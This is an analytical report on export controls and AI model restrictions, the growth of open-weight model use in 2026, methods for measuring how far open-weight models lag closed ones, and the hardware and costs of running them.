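*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) disputed that the controls had pushed American companies out of the market. Earlier reports had emphasised that the US share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, but by 2013, under the same rules, it had risen to 69%. The fall coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, when the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. In 2001 the State Department blamed the decline on stronger competition and technical faults as well as regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

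The timing also weakens the case. Industry figures count a satellite's revenue in the year it launches, often several years after the order, so the high share in 1996–1998 came partly from satellites ordered under earlier ITAR controls. The first ITAR-free satellite launched in April 2005. If Alcatel's share was a share of revenue, it had therefore doubled before ITAR-free satellites contributed to it.

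The substitute eventually failed, and by 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned its ITAR-free line. A State Department investigation found that its most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite had contained controlled American parts all along, because some suppliers had failed to obtain licences. When Congress moved commercial satellites to less restrictive rules in 2014, it kept the ban on sending them to China, and Hoffner found the ban still in force in 2020.

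Substitutes were slow to appear for several reasons. A satellite usually takes at least three years to develop and launch, and often much longer. European manufacturers relied on American components, so the control also covered parts of their satellites. The market was limited because the main reason to buy an ITAR-free satellite was to launch it from China.

The control kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but China continued to develop its own space industry and launched a test satellite for its navigation system in 2000. Europe was also building a navigation system. Both had military and economic reasons to build their own systems regardless of US policy. Hoffner considers it an open question how much the rules slowed China down.

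### Chip controls and DeepSeek

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and of the equipment needed to make them. It tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. The controls have produced a substantial domestic industry in China, but the country still depends on American technology.

Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, says it had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Huang wants to sell chips there, but independent figures also show a large fall. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% in the first half of 2026 and its Chinese rival Huawei's at 28% (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Chinese chips together now have more than half of their home market, according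 to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

Nearly four years after the first controls, the change has been slower in training the most capable models, as Li's title indicates. A Chinese research team quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields* pointed to immature substitute products and missing links in the supply chain. A restriction lasts longer when it also covers the inputs to its substitutes. These controls covered the machines that a Chinese manufacturer would need to produce a competing chip, which contributed to the missing links.

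The American controls caused only part of the fall in Nvidia's share. President Trump eventually agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip in China, but by then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips. A foreign supplier may therefore not regain its customers when a restriction ends, because their own government has given them a new reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose V3 and R1 models attracted worldwide attention in the winter of 2024–25, built those models with American hardware that the rules still allowed, not with a Chinese replacement. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that they relied on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US rules. DeepSeek's rise therefore does not prove that the controls backfired, although it is often presented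 that way.

The shortage of better chips may have pushed DeepSeek to use its computing power more efficiently. But efficiency saves money even for developers with unlimited access to chips, so DeepSeek might have made many of the same improvements anyway. Its success shows that the controls did not prevent a Chinese company from producing a competitive open-weight model, but it isn't evidence that they helped, and DeepSeek could well have done better with more and better chips.

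### What users did after 12 June 2026

The public usage reports for 2026 show a large increase in open-weight use over the whole year. They don't track the users who lost Fable 5, so they can't show how many moved to Opus 4.8, chose another company's model, downloaded an open-weight one or waited 19 days.

Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from dozens of companies through a single connection. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported in September that eight of OpenRouter's top ten models by tokens processed in August were open-weight. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek became the leading developer by weekly text requests on 3 August, after Google had held first place for 51 weeks.

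OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers the full year to November. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports similar data from Vercel, a web-hosting company with a competing service. The size of the shift depends heavily on what one measures:

| Measure | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, week of 1 December 2025 | 31% | 69% |
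| Tokens on OpenRouter, week of 23 November 2026 | 78% | 22% |
| Spending on OpenRouter, late 2026 | Just over a quarter | Nearly three-quarters |
| Tokens through Vercel's service, August 2026 | 56% | 44% |
| Developers using such models, Mozilla survey | 79% | 71% |

Use of closed models on OpenRouter grew even as their share of tokens fell. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Over that period, closed models went from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to about 55 trillion, a roughly fifteenfold increase. Open-weight models grew more than a hundredfold, but most of that growth was new traffic rather than work taken from closed models.

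OpenRouter attributes the growth mainly to better open-weight models and to agents, which often call a model many times for one task. Agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. In October their average request was about 24 times as long as a human user's, so small differences in price mattered much more. Kitson also says the balance between price and performance matters increasingly when choosing a model.

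Routed traffic has other limits as evidence about restrictions. It leaves out people who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, use a chat application or run a model on their own computers. The last group is especially important because a user who downloads a model to escape future restrictions disappears from the data. Customers of a routing service can also switch models unusually easily, so they may respond to a restriction more quickly than a bank or hospital with a single supplier. Traffic figures alone also don't show why a customer chose a model or whether it worked as well as the one it replaced.

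The timing offers little evidence that the June suspension caused the shift. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 for only three days before the order, and the model returned a month before DeepSeek took first place in August. DeepSeek overtook Google, whose models the order did not cover. The suspension could still have led some customers to test open-weight models, but the published totals do not separate them from the many who wanted a lower price.

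### Showing that a restriction sped up a substitute

People had reasons to use open-weight models before any government restricted a closed one. Some want lower prices, and some want control over their data. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Others do not want to depend on a competitor, as in the dispute between OpenAI and the owner of Cursor. Demand from all these users would have kept growing without the June directive.

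Developers also start work on substitutes long before they advertise them as an answer to a restriction. For example, the Japanese company Sakana AI markets its orchestration product Fugu as an answer to restrictions on frontier models, but Fugu was already in beta in April 2026, two months before the directive. A restriction can help sell such a product without having caused its development.

To tell whether a restriction sped up a substitute, one has to estimate when the substitute would have arrived without it. Suppose a developer's plans from May set a release date of 1 December. In June a government restricts a competing model, new customers provide money for more computing power, and the developer releases its model on 1 October. The restriction has brought the substitute forward by two months. For users with no earlier alternative, this shortens the delay caused by the restriction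 by up to two months. If the developer had already planned to release on 1 October, the same product with the same advertising would not be evidence of acceleration.

Dated plans, budgets and contracts would be much better evidence than marketing, especially if they showed whether investors approved new funding after the restriction, whether they cited the restriction as their reason, and whether the developer used the money to finish sooner. If customers go back as soon as access returns, the restriction caused a temporary switch, whereas continued payments for a substitute suggest a lasting change.

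The strongest evidence comes from comparing people or firms affected by a restriction with similar ones that were not. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, did this for a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian products with military uses. The government first listed 77 categories of goods, then removed 18 after a review, so the researchers could compare Chinese firms that imported the restricted goods with firms that imported the goods removed from the list.

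Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms increased their research spending by 49.1%, patenting by 41.3% and number of active inventors by 30.4%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications for related technology. This is good evidence that a control can stimulate efforts to replace what it blocks. But patents measure effort and invention, not whether or when a customer could buy a satisfactory replacement. Research on the US Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive American technology, has produced conflicting results. One analysis found fewer and weaker patents among listed Chinese firms, while another found more research and more patents.

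Anthropic, OpenRouter or a large cloud company could apply the same method to the June suspension. Suppose firms using Fable 5 raised the open-weight share of their AI work from 20% to 32% between early June and September, while similar firms that had used only OpenAI's models went from 20% to 28%. The suspension would account for about 4 percentage points of the 12-point rise, and the other 8 would reflect lower prices, better models and whatever else affected both groups. The 4-point estimate could be too low, because firms that used only OpenAI's models might also have added an open-weight backup after seeing what happened to Anthropic's customers.

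## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three to six months on most measures of general capability. On tests with unpublished questions, the gap was closer to eight to ten months. Both figures can be right, because the measured lag depends on the choice of tests, the rule for matching one model with another, and the dates used.

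### Turning scores into months

Measuring the lag requires placing closed and open-weight models on a common scale. The lag is the time between the release of the best open-weight model and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

Raschka (2026) measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models from different years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

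Other reasonable choices of date give different lags. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. That is the relevant figure for a customer who is willing to use a Chinese company's servers. Raschka put K3.1 Pro, still the best open-weight model, 93 days behind as of 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so an average over every day is longer than an average over release days alone.

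All these figures measure a backward-looking lag, the time since closed models were at the level open-weight models have now reached. Someone about to restrict a new model needs the forward-looking lag, the time until an open-weight model matches it, which nobody can measure in advance. The backward-looking lag is a fair guess if open-weight models keep improving at the pace closed ones recently did. It is likely to be too short just after a closed model makes an unusually large jump, because the jump raises the level to match but doesn't change when closed models passed the current open-weight score.

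### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor way to compare models because it stops separating them once they all answer nearly every question, and developers often don't run new models on old benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines more than 45 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* page.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which comes from the scoring of human exams. Each model has a single capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The usual formula for a model's expected score is

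score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Epoch fits the values for all models and benchmarks together, so that the expected scores come as close as possible to the real ones.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 140, a hard one has a difficulty of 155, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 would score 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 158 would score 97% and 65%. The same 8-point difference in capability raises the score by 9 percentage points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one. An average of raw scores would depend heavily on how many easy tests it included, whereas the formula accounts for each test's difficulty. It also allows comparisons between models evaluated on different tests, provided enough of the tests overlap.

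The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The method's main weakness is its assumption that one number can describe a model, which works badly for a model that is excellent at programming but mediocre at mathematics.

### Four months or six

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. This lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

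Epoch AI calculated the 2026 figure by finding, for each day, the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better than the best open-weight model. To test this, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous because an open-weight model can count as caught up with a closed model that is probably better. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate index score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

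Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the choice of rule can change the measured lag. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November, so on best estimates K2.6 was at least five months behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 in December, but the uncertainty is large enough that the generous rule might count K2.6 as level with it, which would shorten the lag to little more than four months.

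One can also convert the gap in points directly into months:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year.

Converting a gap in ECI points to months depends on how fast the frontier is rising. For some time after April 2024, it rose by about 15 points a year, and at that pace a gap of 8 points equals 6.4 months. At 25 points a year, which scaling01 estimated for Anthropic's models in July 2026, the same gap equals 3.8 months.

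For somebody who wants to know when an open-weight model will be as good as a restricted one, the stricter estimate of six months is the better reading of Epoch's data. Dividing Epoch's 8 points by six months implies that the frontier was gaining 16 points a year, close to the older trend. Dividing by four months gives 24 points a year, but this overstates the pace because the generous rule shortens the lag without reducing the points.

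### Private tests, task length and a government evaluation

A separate 2026 analysis compared models on 17 individual benchmarks rather than on a common scale. For each benchmark, it used score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model passed a threshold to when the first open-weight model did. About 110 such intervals gave a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones.

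The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train harder towards public tests. Epoch cites similar evidence as a reason its own estimate may be too low. But the private and public tests also differed in other ways. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so open-weight models might just be weaker at reasoning. Evaluators also tend to run private tests through outside hosting companies, to keep Chinese developers from seeing the questions, and a faulty installation can lower an open-weight model's score. Some of the private tests may also have favoured closed models, since OpenAI had access to one of them, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The private-test estimate of eight to ten months could therefore be somewhat too long, though it is probably a better guide to unfamiliar work than the public-test figure.

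Mozilla instead estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete, and put it at about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research organisation that measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they could manage tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. When the best closed model managed 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight model would have managed tasks of about seven hours at the same success rate. A user would notice this difference on ten-hour tasks but might hardly notice it on two-hour ones.

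Mozilla also found that task length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models, using a calculation it describes as a simplified reproduction. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. However, the rates come from a short period, and other forecasts of this kind have been inaccurate.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about level overall with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI fitted a simpler version of Epoch's formula, without the slope, to 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which avoids faulty hosting. For the closed models, it switched off the outer layer of safeguards so that refusals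 would not lower their scores. The public can use those models only with the safeguards on, so for some tasks the practical gap could be smaller than CAISI measured.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models vary widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimated a lag of 3.4 months by matching it with GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, an average of about ten tests calculated by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai, the model's developer, placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it between three weeks and two months behind.

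CAISI's separate scores explain much of this spread:

| Benchmark | Task | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Yes | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
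| OTIS AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |

The tests in the last two rows can't separate the three models because, as with the easy test in the example above, all three answer almost everything correctly. GLM-5.2's lag therefore looks negligible in those rows. Even the best scores on PortBench are well below the maximum, and there GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at this work than Opus 4.6, which is older than both of the models Z.ai had compared it with.

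The estimated lag also depends on testing conditions. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. On tests where the leading models are a few points apart, a change of that size could alter the estimated lag by months.

Analysts disagree even about whether the lag is shrinking. According to yaroslavvb, it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras. It finds that in each new era, open-weight models caught up with the first leading closed model in about half the time it took in the previous era. They took 8.5 months in the second era and 4.8 months in the third. The 17-benchmark analysis found instead that the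 gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, offers the best explanation. In June 2026 Dborin extended the Intelligence Index trend and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 separate measures from the same company and found that their average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. Much of the overall improvement had come in coding, so an index that gives coding a large weight will show open-weight models catching up faster than they are on most other work. On 3 December itself, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on the Progress Index.

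The evidence that the lag is shrinking is good for coding and agents but weak for general capability. Cloutier and colleagues' finding that the lag halved also rests on only three eras, and they chose the boundaries and tests for each.

### Where Kimi K3 equalled closed models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model came close enough to the leading American models to revive the argument that Chinese developers had caught up. Moonshot published results for 35 tests. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The Decoder reported that K3 came first in about seven. It also noted that Moonshot used one of three harnesses depending on the test, so the conditions varied.

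Moonshot's choice of tests affects what these totals mean. Of the 35, 24 covered vision or work as an agent. None covered very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them. The following results give a broader picture:

| Task | Test | Kimi K3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building web pages | Frontend Code Arena | 1679 Elo, first place | All lower |
| Automating work in business software | AutomationBench-AA | 53%, first place | All lower |
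| Working through text commands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 |
| Resolving software-engineering tickets | FrontierSWE | 81.2 | Fable 5: 86.6 |
| Professional knowledge work | GDPval-AA v2 | 1668 Elo | Fable 5: 1760 Elo |
| Very difficult mathematics | FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro, seven months older |

The Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE figures appear to come from Moonshot, and independent organisations produced the rest. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale Fable 5's 92-point lead in knowledge work means judges would prefer its answer to K3's about 63% of the time. K3 would win the rest, so it could be a good enough substitute for many such jobs.

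Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also came second to Fable 5 on the company's private test of long office tasks. Moonshot could not have trained on those questions, so this result is good evidence that K3's ability extended beyond well-known benchmarks.

The same company found that K3's hallucination rate, meaning how often it gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, was 51%, up from 39% for Kimi K2.6. But K3 also answered more questions correctly, 46% against 33%, so its wrong answers rose only from about 26% of all questions to 28%. That slight increase still matters for users who can't easily check the answers.

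K3's overall lag again depended on the scale used. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 placed it between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. A preliminary, unofficial ECI score of 155.5 placed it between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Raschka calculated a lag of 95 days on the Progress Index, counting to the day the weights were released. The Intelligence Index and ECI estimates differ largely because agent work and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, while the ECI estimate included FrontierMath and chess puzzles. CAISI reported that K3 ranked above GLM-5.2 in early government tests of hacking.

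K3's ECI score also fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, as the commentator thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3*. K3 is a strong model and much larger than earlier open-weight models, but its score was about what continued progress would have produced and is not evidence of a sudden acceleration.

Benchmarks also leave out some of what makes a model useful. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the four agent tests that Cloutier and colleagues combined, but they report that SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products around the model and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work. One firm's preference is weak evidence, and habit may explain some of it. But like the private tests, it suggests that the gap is larger in practice than on public benchmarks.

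### The newest models, to December 2026

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial training on text. Moonshot AI reports in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

Independent testing supported the claim of near-parity at launch. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page gives the model 55 on the Intelligence Index. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each scored 53. The score is lower than K3's 57 in July because Artificial Analysis had since changed the tests in the index, so the two scores are not comparable.

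The near-parity lasted only weeks. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by 4 December K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index. Another revision of the index could explain part of the change, but newer closed models had also come out. On the Progress Index, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 against Kimi's 337. It would have been reasonable in late October to conclude from the evidence that open-weight models had caught up, but that conclusion would have been out of date by December.

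The lag is about twice as long for users who cannot use Chinese models, for instance because their government or employer forbids it. The best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had come out two days earlier. It scored 323, a level that Fable 5 had reached 177 days before. American developers had been further behind until the autumn. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two US models from October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert estimated that the new releases, including Meta's Muse Spark Open, the stronger of those two, had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese models.

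### Errors and how to detect them

Leaked benchmark questions make a lag look shorter than it is. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model can repeat answers it could not have worked out. Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely imitate a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. In either case, the model's score drops sharply on new or private questions. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on the private PortBench, which fits this pattern. But the two tests involve different work, so GLM-5.2 might simply be worse at rewriting programs than at repairing them. A cleaner check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets.

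Leaks can also benefit closed models. A leak distorts the measured lag only when it helps one side more than the other. If it mainly helps closed models, the lag looks longer than it is.

When a restriction concerns one capability, only tests of that capability give a useful measure of the lag, because lags vary widely between tasks and an average hides the differences. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly, well above its general average of four months. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Mozilla reports 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A law firm that searches very long case files would learn little from the four-month average, and a web designer in July 2026 could have used Kimi K3 with no lag.

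Leaving unreleased models out of the baseline also makes the lag look too short. Developers often finish a model long before they release it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Measuring the lag from an earlier date, when someone was already using the model, reveals the error.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public, allows a rough calculation. It had no official ECI score, but scaling01 estimated one of 161, against 160 for Fable 5. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, so it had probably reached the general level of Mythos Preview by the time its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then depends on the starting date:

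| Start of the clock | Date in 2026 | Months until 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview | 24 February | 8.3 |
| Selected partners could use it | 7 April | 6.9 |
| The public could use the similar Fable 5 | 9 June | 4.9 |

A lag measured only against public models would start in June and miss two months in which only Anthropic's partners had the capability. For a user who would have bought Mythos Preview in April if Anthropic had sold it, the lag should start in April.

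In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after that model's release to partners. If K3.1 Pro did reach it in November, the forecast date was about four months too late. The size of the error is uncertain because the two estimates use different scales, but it suggests how far off a forecast of the lag can be, even one based on a careful reading of the trend.

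## Working out what it takes to run an open-weight substitute

Open-weight models are free to download, but in late 2026 the strongest ones needed a server with at least eight data-centre chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars a month to rent. For most users, paying a hosting company to run the model is much quicker and cheaper.

### How much memory a model needs

AI chips work quickly only with numbers in their own memory, so the first question is whether a model's weights fit:

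memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own paper, describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its weights would take up 1.6 terabytes (TB) at 8 bits per parameter and 0.8 TB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits rounds each parameter more coarsely, which can make a model less accurate. DeepSeek limited the loss of accuracy by including the 4-bit rounding in part of the training. It used 4 bits for most parameters and 8 for the rest, so the files are slightly larger than 0.8 TB. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists the model's size as 865 gigabytes (GB) for the preview version and 893 GB for the official release.

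Either version fits easily on a current eight-chip server. NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB of chip memory for its DGX B300, which leaves 0.5 TB free even with the 8-bit weights loaded. Eight older H200 chips have 1.13 TB in total, and on them vLLM limits the model to 800,000 tokens of text at a time instead of a million. Eight of the even older H100 chips have only 640 GB, too little to hold the weights, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

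The spare memory is needed to hold the intermediate results a model stores for text it has already read. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's newer, smaller model needs 890 bytes per token for the main part of this store, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model used about 437 times as much per token, so the same text would have needed 389 GB for a single user. The reduction lets one server work on many long tasks at once.

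### Why only some parameters are active

V4-Pro and most other large open-weight models contain many small networks called experts. The model selects only a few of them to process each token. Kimi K3, for example, selects 16 of 896.

V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3%, for each token. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so V4-Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token instead of the 3.2 trillion it would need if it used every parameter. The chips also read fewer weights from memory for each token, which makes answers faster.

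A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory requirement, because the next token may need different experts, and loading them from disk each time would be far too slow. A model can therefore need little computation per token and still require a very large server.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 0.28 TB | 0.14 TB |
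| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 8–16 billion | 0.75 TB | 0.37 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

At 4 bits, Kimi K3 also fits within the 2.1 TB of memory in a B300 server, and Dell's listing of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* names such a server as compatible. But according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. That recommendation is probably for serving many people efficiently, whereas a small team could use one server if it accepted slower answers.

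The memory needed for a given level of ability is also falling. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash had about the same knowledge, reasoning and coding ability as V4-Pro after initial training, with about a third of the parameters. At 4 bits it would fit on the H100 server that is too small for V4-Pro. DeepSeek acknowledges that the smaller model still trails much larger models on scientific work that requires expert knowledge.

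### What a smaller machine gives up

Mozilla used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to compare the best models that run on each size of hardware. The best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that runs on one chip scored 23 points below. Both gaps are much larger than the three points that separated the best open-weight model from the leading closed one in September 2026.

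How much a user loses by being limited to one server depends on the server. If K3 runs acceptably on eight B300 chips, a user with that server gives up only the three points. V4-Pro fits more easily and comes close to K3 on some tests. Its official release scored 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where K3 scored 88.3, and 62.7 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, where K3 scored 67.5. These are the developers' own figures on public tests, so the gap could be wider on unfamiliar work.

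V4-Pro's preview version had scored only 12.8 on DeepSWE. The official release has the same basic structure and is almost the same size, so anyone who already had a suitable server could get the improvement by downloading a new file.

Single-chip machines vary widely. NVIDIA's DGX Station, a professional workstation, has one chip with 252 GB of its own memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA DGX Station Upgraded With GB300 Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip*. It can run V4-Flash, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* includes instructions. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash, given more time, reasons about as well as V4-Pro, but that it has less knowledge and does worse on the hardest agent tasks.

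NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming chip, has 32 GB of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits. Epoch AI found in an older estimate that this chip, at under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

### Own hardware, a rented server or a hosting company

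The table compares the three ways to run a large open-weight model. The rental figures are for eight B300 chips running all month.

| | Cost | Privacy | Speed | Exposure to another cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | High initial cost, then electricity and staff | Data stays with the user | Slow to set up; the owner decides how many people share it | Nobody can switch it off remotely |
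| Rented server | About $25,000 to $63,000 a month, plus staff | Data sits on a cloud company's machines | Quick to set up if chips are available | The cloud company can end the contract or raise the price |
| Hosting company | A price per token | The host can see requests | Ready almost at once; answers may slow when the host is busy | The host can refuse, but another may offer the same model |

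The rental estimate is wide because sources give different prices for the B300. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* uses a retail price of $4.25 per chip per hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 for late November. Differences in contract length may explain part of the gap, but prices have also risen. According to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median hourly price for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, so renters can lose affordable access even without a new restriction.

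For most organisations, a hosting company is much cheaper than a rented server because they pay only for what they use. Moonshot's list price for K3 was $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for input that the service had recently processed, and $15 for output. Suppose a small company's agents use 500 million tokens of new input, 2 billion of repeated input and 100 million of output in a month. The bill is

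500 × $3 + 2,000 × $0.30 + 100 × $15 = $3,600.

The company would need 7 to 18 times as much work before renting a server cost less, even with staff costs left out. Other hosts may charge more or less than Moonshot, and K3's licence requires the larger ones to make a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026).

Hosts can charge so little because many customers share each chip. SemiAnalysis measured V4-Pro doing agentic coding work on B300 chips. Each chip processed about 72,000 tokens a second while serving many users in parallel at 50 or more tokens a second each. At 200 tokens a second per user, it processed only about 4,400, so each token cost about 16 times as much. A team with its own server may have too few users to keep it busy, and would then be paying for idle chips.

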